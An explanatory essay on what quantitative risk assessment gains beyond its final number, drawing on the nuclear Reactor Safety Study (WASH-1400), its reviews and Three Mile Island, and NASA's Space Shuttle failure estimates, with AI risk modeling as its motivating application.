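# When the Act of Quantifying AI Risk Matters More than the Number

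## What could be gained from estimating a risk, apart from the estimate

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how likely possible harms are and how large they would be. Engineers developed its methods for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where they usually call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the sequences of events that lead to an accident, give each a probability and a consequence, and combine them. Intelligence analysts and forecasters use looser versions of the method. More recently, researchers have applied it to harms from artificial intelligence that range from cyberattacks to human extinction.

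Few of those AI harms have left accident records to check an estimate against, and advocates often defend quantification on grounds other than accuracy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, holds that building a model is worthwhile "prior to full quantification" because it clarifies assumptions and reveals gaps in the evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the same claim for its own six-step procedure. The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis had already argued in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003) that engineers do these assessments to understand how a system can fail and to rank the failures, "not to produce a set of numbers".

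For example, two analysts estimate the chance that an intruder will damage a company's network this year. Both use decomposition, which means splitting the question into steps: someone attempts an attack, the attack gets past the defences, and the staff fail to contain it. Analyst A multiplies 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 and gets 10%. Analyst B multiplies 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 and also gets 10%. The company can afford one new measure. Deterrence would cut the chance of an attempt to 0.2, and a night-time response team would cut the chance of failed containment to 0.125.

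| | No new measure | Deterrence | Response team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Analyst B | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The analysts agree on the total and would spend the money differently. Had they exchanged only their totals, they would have gone away thinking that they agreed. (The difference arises because each measure brings a step down to a fixed level. A measure that halved a step would halve the total, whichever step it was.)

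This kind of gain is a process benefit, meaning that it would remain if the analysts threw away the final number. That number, here 10%, is the absolute estimate. In this example, someone who values the process still can't dismiss all the figures, because A and B need the 0.8 and the 0.25 to see where they differ.

### Gains that do not need the total

Writing the steps down exposes assumptions, starting with the assumption that their probabilities can be multiplied. As Paté-Cornell (2025) states in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the probability of two events together equals the probability of one times the probability of the other *given the first*. So the 0.5 for getting past the defences has to describe the people who would attack this company, who may be more skilled than average. Paté-Cornell argues that verbal assessments generally leave out such dependencies. Numerical ones often do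 too. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, seldom with good reason, and that the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten for five parameters to forty-five for ten. A written model gives critics the chance to notice the assumption, but they still have to check for it.

That chance depends on a record that outsiders can audit. Apostolakis treats review by independent experts as part of the method and would not base any decision on unreviewed results. He reports that outside reviews significantly affected assessments of reactors, the International Space Station and a US Army incinerator for chemical weapons.

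Researchers can also use the gaps in a model to decide what to study. Nuclear risk assessments dealt badly with operators who make an accident worse by taking a wrong action rather than by failing to take the right one. Apostolakis credits the assessments with showing what experts did not know about these errors, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for research on them even when money was short.

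Finally, the estimator may change their mind. Someone who would offhandedly have put the network risk at 1%, and who then accepts A's three factors, holds two beliefs that cannot both be right and has to revise at least one. The revision may not be an improvement, because the three factors may leave out a route to the damage, or 0.8 may have been a careless guess. Exposing an assumption is useful even to people who never learn the true risk, but changing one's mind is a gain only if the new belief is more accurate.

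### What only a number can give

People can score forecasts for accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, for a score of 0.065. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the expected score. A person who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

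Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version adds the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the modern range. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42. Calibration alone is therefore a weak test, because someone who cannot tell a wet day from a dry one can pass it.

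Scoring works poorly for catastrophes. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, but one year without a disaster is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Checking an estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) to within a small factor would take an enormous record.

Numbers can also be combined across people, whereas "unlikely" and "a real danger" can't be averaged. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) describes weighted averages that produce a better forecast from a crowd's estimates. The result also depends on which numbers are averaged. Averaging the totals of A and B gives 10% and hides their disagreement, while averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.375,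 or 11.25%.

Checking a risk against a threshold depends on the accuracy of the absolute estimate. According to *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the NRC has a subsidiary goal that the frequency of core damage should stay below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a designer can show approximate compliance by calculating that frequency. If a plant's true frequency is ten times the calculated one, the plant may miss the goal even though the calculation shows that it complies.

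Estimating a risk in dollars makes it possible to weigh the cost of reducing it against the benefit. *Sidebar #4*, an essay on risk registers, asks whether it is worth paying $1,000 to reduce a risk from "High" to "Medium". That can't be answered from the labels alone. If the same $1,000 reduces an expected loss from $3,000 to $1,000, the expected net gain is $1,000.

### Three questions, and two things to judge

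Risk is usually defined as more than one number. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the full set of triplets, each made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The NRC still defines risk by the same three questions, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to AI.

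Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence". Under it, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, but few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick argue that "a single number is not a big enough concept" for risk. They want a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much, and a family of such curves to show how unsure the analyst is. They also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. When a critic objects that the analysis omits the unknown, the question becomes what probability to give that category. The main evidence is that no such scenario has yet occurred, which is fairly strong for a machine with thousands of years of combined operation but weak for a new one.

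A list of triplets can also be used to rank causes or scenarios by their share of the risk, and this ranking can be right even when the absolute estimate is wrong. Suppose that a model gives three causes of an accident probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 in a million, and that each is ten times too low. The absolute estimate is then badly wrong, but the ranking and the shares are exactly right. Conversely, A and B reach the same total, although at most one of them has the steps right.

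The chemical-weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, shows how ranking scenarios by risk can help. Apostolakis recounts that, while the plant was under construction, analysts found that one scenario dominated the risk to workers: vapour from the chemical agent could build up in an airlock on the furnace feed and ignite. Engineers added a vent, and managers limited how long any item could stay in the airlock. People could see that these changes made sense without trusting the plant's total risk figure.

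Rankings can also be unreliable, particularly when they compare results from different models. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear risk studies, points to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee nuclear plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The order stayed the same, but anyone who had used the first ratio to divide a safety budget would have misallocated the money.

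Kaplan and Garrick would not have welcomed separating the ranking of risks from the estimates. They call "relative risk" an awkward notion, which engineers introduced to compare designs when they had little confidence in the individual figures. They propose instead to include the uncertainty in the risk and compare the two designs' curves side by side. But this loses information when both designs depend on the same uncertain quantity. Suppose nobody knows a valve's failure rate to within a factor of ten. One design has one such valve and the other has two, and any valve failure causes an accident. The two sets of curves overlap heavily, but the single-valve design is safer whatever the failure rate is. Confidence in the ranking should therefore be assessed separately from confidence in the estimates.

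Some of the benefits of estimating a risk depend on the numbers, so it is misleading to treat the process and the number as alternatives. In Apostolakis's procedure, analysts build scenarios with diagrams called fault trees and event trees, estimate the probabilities, and only then rank the scenarios by expected frequency. His claim that nobody does this "to produce a set of numbers" is fair as a remark about purpose, but the ranking he values could not exist without them. Jackson and colleagues likewise count finding the main sources of expert disagreement among the things that quantification provides, not among those that come before it.

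### Why words are not a neutral alternative

Stating odds can reveal disagreements that careful language hides, which is useful even to someone who distrusts all these figures. In March 1951 US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while his questioner had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, whose odds ran from 20–80 to 80–20.

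These colleagues had worked over the text and agreed on its wording, but the phrase had let them sign the same sentence while holding opposite views of whether an attack was likely. Their disagreement came out only when they were asked for numbers. Discovering it would have been just as valuable whatever the right odds were, so it is a clear example of a process benefit.

Kent proposed giving estimative phrases fixed numerical meanings. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. Three other phrases covered most of the remaining range, though a danger of 15% fell between two bands. He also wanted to reserve "possible", without modifiers, for important matters on which the evidence supported no odds, an exception that people who estimate novel risks might bear in mind. Colleagues whom he called the "poets" resisted.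 One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision", and Kent conceded their best point, that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

Misreadings of this kind can do serious harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that their report to President Kennedy said "a fair chance", and that he took the odds to be favourable. The same researchers coarsened 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events into the categories that common verbal expressions imply, and found that accuracy consistently fell. The loss was especially large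 for very rare events, as Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and most catastrophic risks are of that kind. However, the forecasts concerned questions that resolved within a forecasting tournament, so the result shows that people can make fine distinctions about events such as elections and missile tests, but not that they can do so about events with no precedent.

Touzet and colleagues argue for quantifying AI risk, but they warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially when the numbers look precise. Experiments on how readers respond to precise figures only partly support this.

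### Four questions for any case

Whether an estimate was worth making depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **What did the exercise reveal?** An assumption or a disagreement counts if the people concerned had not already seen it. A tidier statement of what everyone knew does not.
2. **Was the number accurate?** The absolute estimate and the relative ranking need separate answers, and for rare events the honest answer may be that nobody can tell yet.
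3. **Which of the two changed a decision?** A finding can be true and new and still leave every budget and design as it was. Where something did change, as at Tooele, one can ask whether the same people would have acted without the figures.
4. **Did the figure mislead anyone?** The main danger is false assurance, meaning confidence in safety that a figure or rating produces and its evidence does not justify. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, go further and suspect the process as well: a long analysis can itself be a façade behind which the hazard stays in place.

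## The 1975 reactor safety study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Just over three years later, the NRC declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable but told its staff to keep using the method. The case therefore comes close to testing what remains of a risk assessment once people discard the number.

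### Safety without probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, required early US reactors to withstand a set of "credible" accidents. Engineers chose these by judgement and did not calculate the chance of a disaster. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the loss of outside electricity as an example of a credible event, and a meteor strike as an example of one that was possible but not credible. The most serious accident on the list was a sudden break in a large cooling-water pipe, and much of the safety work went into surviving it.

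The AEC's own research made this approach hard to defend in public. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number could exist. A 1965 update raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown, and the AEC looked for a probability to present alongside it.

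The first of two estimates, which a contractor based on sparse operating data, put the rate of major accidents at no more than one in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could still have up to two a year. The second estimate combined judgement with failure data and put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the low end, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. (Bartel gives this comparison for a probability of 10⁻⁶, evidently a misprint for 10⁻¹⁶.) The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

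Manufacturers produced similar figures. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut itself down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries thought the odds were between one in 100 and one in 10,000. At a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays all at once. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, complained of "fake probabilities".

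### Event trees, fault trees and shared causes

Tiny probabilities like these usually come from multiplying the probabilities of several failures as if the failures were independent. WASH-1400 used two kinds of diagram to track which probabilities to multiply. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a leak of cooling water, and works forward. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and each path ends with the core safe or damaged. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of those systems and works backward to its causes. An "and" gate joins faults that must all occur to cause the failure, and an "or" gate joins faults that can each cause it alone. Analysts can use fault trees to estimate how often a whole system fails, even if it never has, as long as they know how often its parts fail. Bell Labs devised fault trees for missiles in 1962. NASA also adopted them,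 but was backing away from them at about the time the nuclear industry began using them.

Suppose a small leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two pumps can then keep the core covered with water. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. Both must fail for the core to melt, so the fault tree has an "and" gate. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both pumps is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A leak that leads to a melted core then happens once in ten million reactor-years.

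Now suppose that the same mechanic services both pumps and, one time in 1,000, leaves both unable to start. Each pump still fails one time in 100 overall, so its test record looks the same as before. The chance of losing both is now 0.001 from the shared error plus about 0.009 × 0.009 from separate failures, or roughly 0.0011, which makes a melted core about eleven times as likely as when the pumps failed independently.

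| Chance that every pump fails | Independent failures | Shared maintenance error |
|---|---|---|
| One pump | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two pumps | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who misses it gets both the total and the remedy wrong. Adding a third pump cuts the risk by a factor of 100 in the first column but by only about 7% in the second. In the second case, it would be better to have a different mechanic service each pump.

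### More meltdowns, smaller disasters

WASH-1400 began when Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished update and the AEC promised him a new study instead. AEC leaders hoped it would bury the Brookhaven figures. Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct the study, but asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of roughly $4 million. They examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

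The Reactor Safety Study put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors expected to be running by 1980. It gave a margin of a factor of five either way, or a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

In May 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen had won the commissioners' approval with a rough estimate of one in a million. Wellock contrasts this with the 1974 draft's one in 17,000 and describes the results as a revelation even to Rasmussen. But the two figures are not for quite the same event, because the early one covered only core melts with serious effects on health. The final report still put the probability of an accident that promptly killed ten or more people at only one in 3 million. The analysts had come to expect that cores would melt more often than anyone had supposed, but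 most melts would do little harm outside the plant.

The causes were also unexpected. Small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break. After a large break the pressure in the reactor falls, and automatic pumps can flood it with water at low pressure. After a small leak the pressure stays high, so operators have to rely on pumps that deliver less water at higher pressure. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list of credible accidents overlooked small mishaps, but it was also asking for looser rules on containment buildings. Now the AEC's own study had reached the same conclusion and estimated how much each cause contributed to the risk.

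### What the Lewis review found

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that the NRC's presentation of the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC convened seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the risk estimate, and may have underrated common causes of failure, which would have lowered it. The team had also extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the margin of error.

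The reviewers were harshest about a calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. A single rod fails with probability 10⁻⁴. If rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 disables the others too, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher.

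They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had made from operating experience. Operators had found a shutdown system inoperable once in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign operation, at the West German reactor with the defective relays. With monthly tests, such a fault would go undetected for about two weeks on average. These figures give a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system has to work, four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. That discrepancy is small by the standards of the 1960s, but readers of the study could not have known it would be.

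Even so, Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They did not object to subjective probabilities as such, and pointed out that racetrack betting odds, which are entirely subjective, match race results remarkably well. Where data were too poor for a reliable estimate, they advised analysts to use the method to "uncover the topology of accident sequences", meaning which failures lead to which, and to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify". They thus explicitly endorsed a process benefit. They would also accept upper and lower bounds in such cases, if the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

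The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, was more willing than the reviewers to say whether the study had overstated or understated the risk. It concluded in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. But it also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, and so agreed with the reviewers that the study was overconfident.

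### An assessment that few could audit

WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick, with no index and no consecutive page numbers. Each of the Lewis reviewers had tried to trace how the study treated some subject, and they describe being sent from the main report to one appendix after another in search of the definitive account.

Lewis and colleagues found important errors in the calculations they could follow. Rasmussen's team had said that strontium leaking through groundwater into a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis's group used the study's own release figures and calculated that it would exceed the limit tenfold. One company that reviewed the draft counted 45 deficiencies, and by its count 34 remained in the final version. The study's staff had often answered critics defensively or not at all.

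So the exercise exposed assumptions only to people with the time and skill to find them. The reviewers spent a year on it and still could not check everything.

### Accidents missing from the trees

No one can draw a tree that includes every possible accident. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged this in its executive summary, but said it was unlikely to have missed anything that would change the overall risk significantly.

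In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker's mistake started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety, and knocked out systems that were supposed to back each other up. The operators saved the reactor by improvising. Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. They added an analysis of Browns Ferry to an appendix and estimated a one in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core.

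Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether that figure was right, because the calculation treated events as random when they had definite causes. For example, four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of the compressed air they shared. The team behind the calculation assumed that the valves could have failed at any moment, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance of an earlier failure. By the same reasoning, the reviewers remarked, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

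The reviewers disagreed about how much else might be missing. Since 1975 nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk, and some reviewers inferred that undiscovered ones could add little more than that. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Their practical advice was the same either way. Most of the events that could disable several systems at once were already known, including fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis, and plants could defend against them directly.

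In 2011 a tsunami disabled emergency power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, still maintained in a 2015 lecture quoted by Bartel that the study had missed no important accident sequence. His claim is more plausible for equipment failures inside a plant running at full power than for fires, floods and accidents during shutdown, which later analysts had to add.

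### How the figures reassured people

Most of the public and policymakers who read any of WASH-1400 read the executive summary. The summary grew out of a section comparing nuclear with everyday risks, which AEC commissioner James Ramey had added with public relations in mind. In the summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It also stated that 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteor to kill 1,000 people. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, had already told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker.

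Officials made the reactor figure look as solid as poker odds and road deaths by placing it beside them. Anyone can work out the odds of a poker hand by counting cards, and road deaths are recorded, but the reactor figure came from a model with wide and disputed margins of error.

The comparisons also counted only people who would die soon after an accident, a restriction the summary explained in a footnote. According to the summary's own tables, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people soon afterward but cause about 170 cancers a year at first, with most of the total spread over a few decades. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked for the charts to be labeled "early fatalities", and Lewis and colleagues called the failure to respond egregious.

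They also reported that people had used the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, which its authors had expressly declined to do. The NRC had contributed to this false assurance by calling the study "a soundly based and impressive work" in its 1975 press release.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC issued a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the study's figures to compare designs or accident sequences, taking the criticisms into account, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. The NRC also ordered a review of past decisions that had relied on the figures. Newspaper coverage was simpler, and *The Washington Post*'s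 headline was that the NRC had called the report unreliable.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve. Operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

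The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had written that WASH-1400 showed all three to be important, and that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect them. This apparent foresight did much to restore the method's reputation, and advocates of AI risk models now cite it as a precedent.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks as a route to core damage, but no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. They had also studied a different manufacturer's reactor. Bartel also credits them with predicting that the containment building would hold, although, according to the executive summary, they expected a molten core to melt through the concrete floor eventually. The category "human error" is broad enough to fit many accidents. It is more impressive that the study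 had pointed to small leaks while regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the accident that happened involved a small leak.

The accident is weaker evidence about the total. Reactors of this general type had run for several hundred reactor-years by then, or roughly 500. Over that period, a core-melt probability of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 2.5% chance of at least one melt. The study's upper bound, one in 4,000, implies about 12%. If the study had overstated the risk twelvefold, as EPRI thought most likely, the chance would have been about 0.2%. One accident cannot settle the question, but it counts against EPRI's correction. However, a 1990 NRC assessment of five plants, with 15 more years of data, found them safer than WASH-1400 had. By then the NRC had also tightened some of its rules.

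The ranking had led to few changes before the accident at Three Mile Island. Engineers had quickly dealt with a check-valve problem that was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in Surry-type reactors. Saul Levine, who ran the study from day to day, had used it to identify rules that were too strict and others that were too weak. But the NRC did not reorganise in response to the general finding that small leaks deserved more attention than large ones. The study had also identified the loss of all AC power as important, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. Nobody can show that quicker action would have prevented the accident.

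### The ranking depended on numbers too

The analysts used leak frequencies, pump failure rates and error rates to derive both the figure of one in 20,000 and the finding that small leaks mattered more than large ones. The finding would stand without the figure, but not without those inputs, because any engineer could have listed small leaks among the possible causes without knowing that they mattered more.

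Some of the rankings also depended on the study's least defensible estimates. Rasmussen's team had concluded that transients were the main source of risk in the boiling-water reactor but less important in the pressurised-water reactor. According to Lewis and colleagues, this difference depended heavily on the estimated probability of failing to shut down, which came from the square-root method they had found indefensible. The team ranked earthquakes as a small contributor to risk partly by the same method, and neglected how many different pairs of safety systems an earthquake could disable. The reviewers did not accept that earthquakes or fires were negligible.

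Errors about common causes mostly affect the estimates for fires, earthquakes and failures of duplicated equipment, and can move these up or down the list. The NRC allowed for this in 1979 by permitting relative comparisons only between cases similar enough that poor data would not invalidate the comparison.

### Risk-informed regulation

The dispute resumed in 2000, when the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the NRC of using seriously flawed risk assessments in ways that increased the danger to the public. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, rejected most of the charges in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000). For example, the critics had claimed that the assessments assumed workers make no serious mistakes. The committee replied that these assessments had first drawn attention to human error.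 It also credited the assessments with specific improvements, such as backup feedwater pumps that start automatically, and noted that common-cause failures had become much rarer.

The committee was less convincing on the large differences between plants of the same design, such as Watts Bar and Sequoyah. It answered that sister plants often differ in equipment and procedures, citing the two units at St. Lucie in Florida, which have different fuel assemblies and numbers of control rods. But it accepted that results also depend on which team does the analysis. Differences between two plants' results may therefore partly reflect differences between the teams that analyzed them.

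The committee conceded that some plants had deficient assessments, though it doubted that the NRC would rely on them. It also conceded that the critics' report was based on outdated summaries because the public could not obtain the full assessments, and it urged the NRC to correct this. Twenty-two years after the Lewis review, outsiders still had trouble auditing the calculations.

US regulators now call their approach "risk-informed". Under 1998 NRC guidance, a company can use a probabilistic risk assessment to support a request to change its plant's licensing basis. Regulators weigh the assessment together with conventional engineering analysis, safety margins and "defence in depth", which means successive protections in case one fails. The company must then monitor the plant for effects that the analysis did not predict. This arrangement limits the damage that a wrong estimate can do.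 When Bartel described it in 2016, many rules were still based on the older, deterministic approach, and the NRC had not acted on a 2012 proposal to formally adopt a risk-based framework.

Regulators have nevertheless returned to using absolute estimates. The 1998 guidance uses estimates of how often a plant's core would suffer severe damage and how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape early in an accident. WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would meet the NRC's goal of less than one in 10,000, but the study's upper bound of one in 4,000 would not.

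## Failure estimates for the Space Shuttle

NASA had stopped using fault trees by the time the Space Shuttle flew. The shuttle, a reusable orbiter launched with two solid-fuel boosters and a large external fuel tank, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger's crew died in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers quoted a tiny probability of disaster with almost no analysis behind it. Between the two accidents, two outside researchers analysed the shuttle's heat shield, and their main product was a list of what to inspect first.

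### Why NASA stopped estimating

*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) reports that during the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the chance of a successful moon mission to be below 5%. NASA's administrator felt that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. A fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts, but Apollo lost nobody in space. Its success seemed to show that the calculations had been worthless, and the head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything".

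The story is well known but poorly documented. NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* introduces it with "Legend has it". One of the main accounts of NASA's attitude, a 1989 magazine article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, is unreferenced and based on interviews, according to a bibliography archived by the University of North Texas.

If the figure was as low as Jones says, it was almost certainly wrong. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that analysts who were unsure how often a part would fail entered a pessimistic rate. This pessimism compounds across parts. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 parts that must all work, and each fails once in 1,000 flights. The chance that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a cautious analyst enters 1 in 100 for every part, the result drops to 37%, and at 3 in 100 it drops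 to 5%. NASA discarded the method along with the figure, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would later discard a bad total but keep the method.

NASA relied on a Critical Items List instead of probabilities. Engineers asked what would happen if each component failed, and labeled a component "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the shuttle and its crew. Paté-Cornell and Dillon object that the label does not reflect how likely the failure is. A Criticality 1 part that hardly ever fails can be less dangerous than a set of backups that fail often and tend to fail together.

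People at NASA soon began quoting failure probabilities again, but without the analysis, casually giving rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million per flight. NASA also needed a formal study of launch accidents because the shuttle was due to carry Galileo, a space probe containing plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that the boosters were the greatest risk, since rockets of that kind had failed in about one launch in 40. NASA set that record aside and, as an "engineering judgment", assumed a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the analysts had gathered data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". The analysts had correctly ranked the boosters as the greatest risk, but NASA overrode the failure rate behind that ranking, and a risk assessment can't expose an assumption to people who have dictated the answer.

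### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of the right-hand booster, had failed in cold weather and let flame reach the fuel tank. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, collected estimates of how often NASA should expect to lose a shuttle. The estimates in his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, range from roughly 1 in 100 by working engineers to 1 in 100,000 by management.

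If NASA had launched a shuttle every day, it would have lost about one every 100 days by the engineers' estimate and about one every 274 years by the managers' estimate. Feynman rounds the second figure to 300 years and asks what could explain "management's fantastic faith in the machinery".

He found a similar spread for the three main engines alone, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

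| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure due to the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds works out to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This excludes the problems that engineers knew about and had not solved.

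The managers also gave figures that contradicted one another. They put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 for both the engines and the whole shuttle, and Jones reports that NASA's Johnson Space Center gave the same figure for the solid boosters. Adding up the parts would have revealed the contradiction, because if the engines and the boosters each fail that often, the shuttle has to fail more often.

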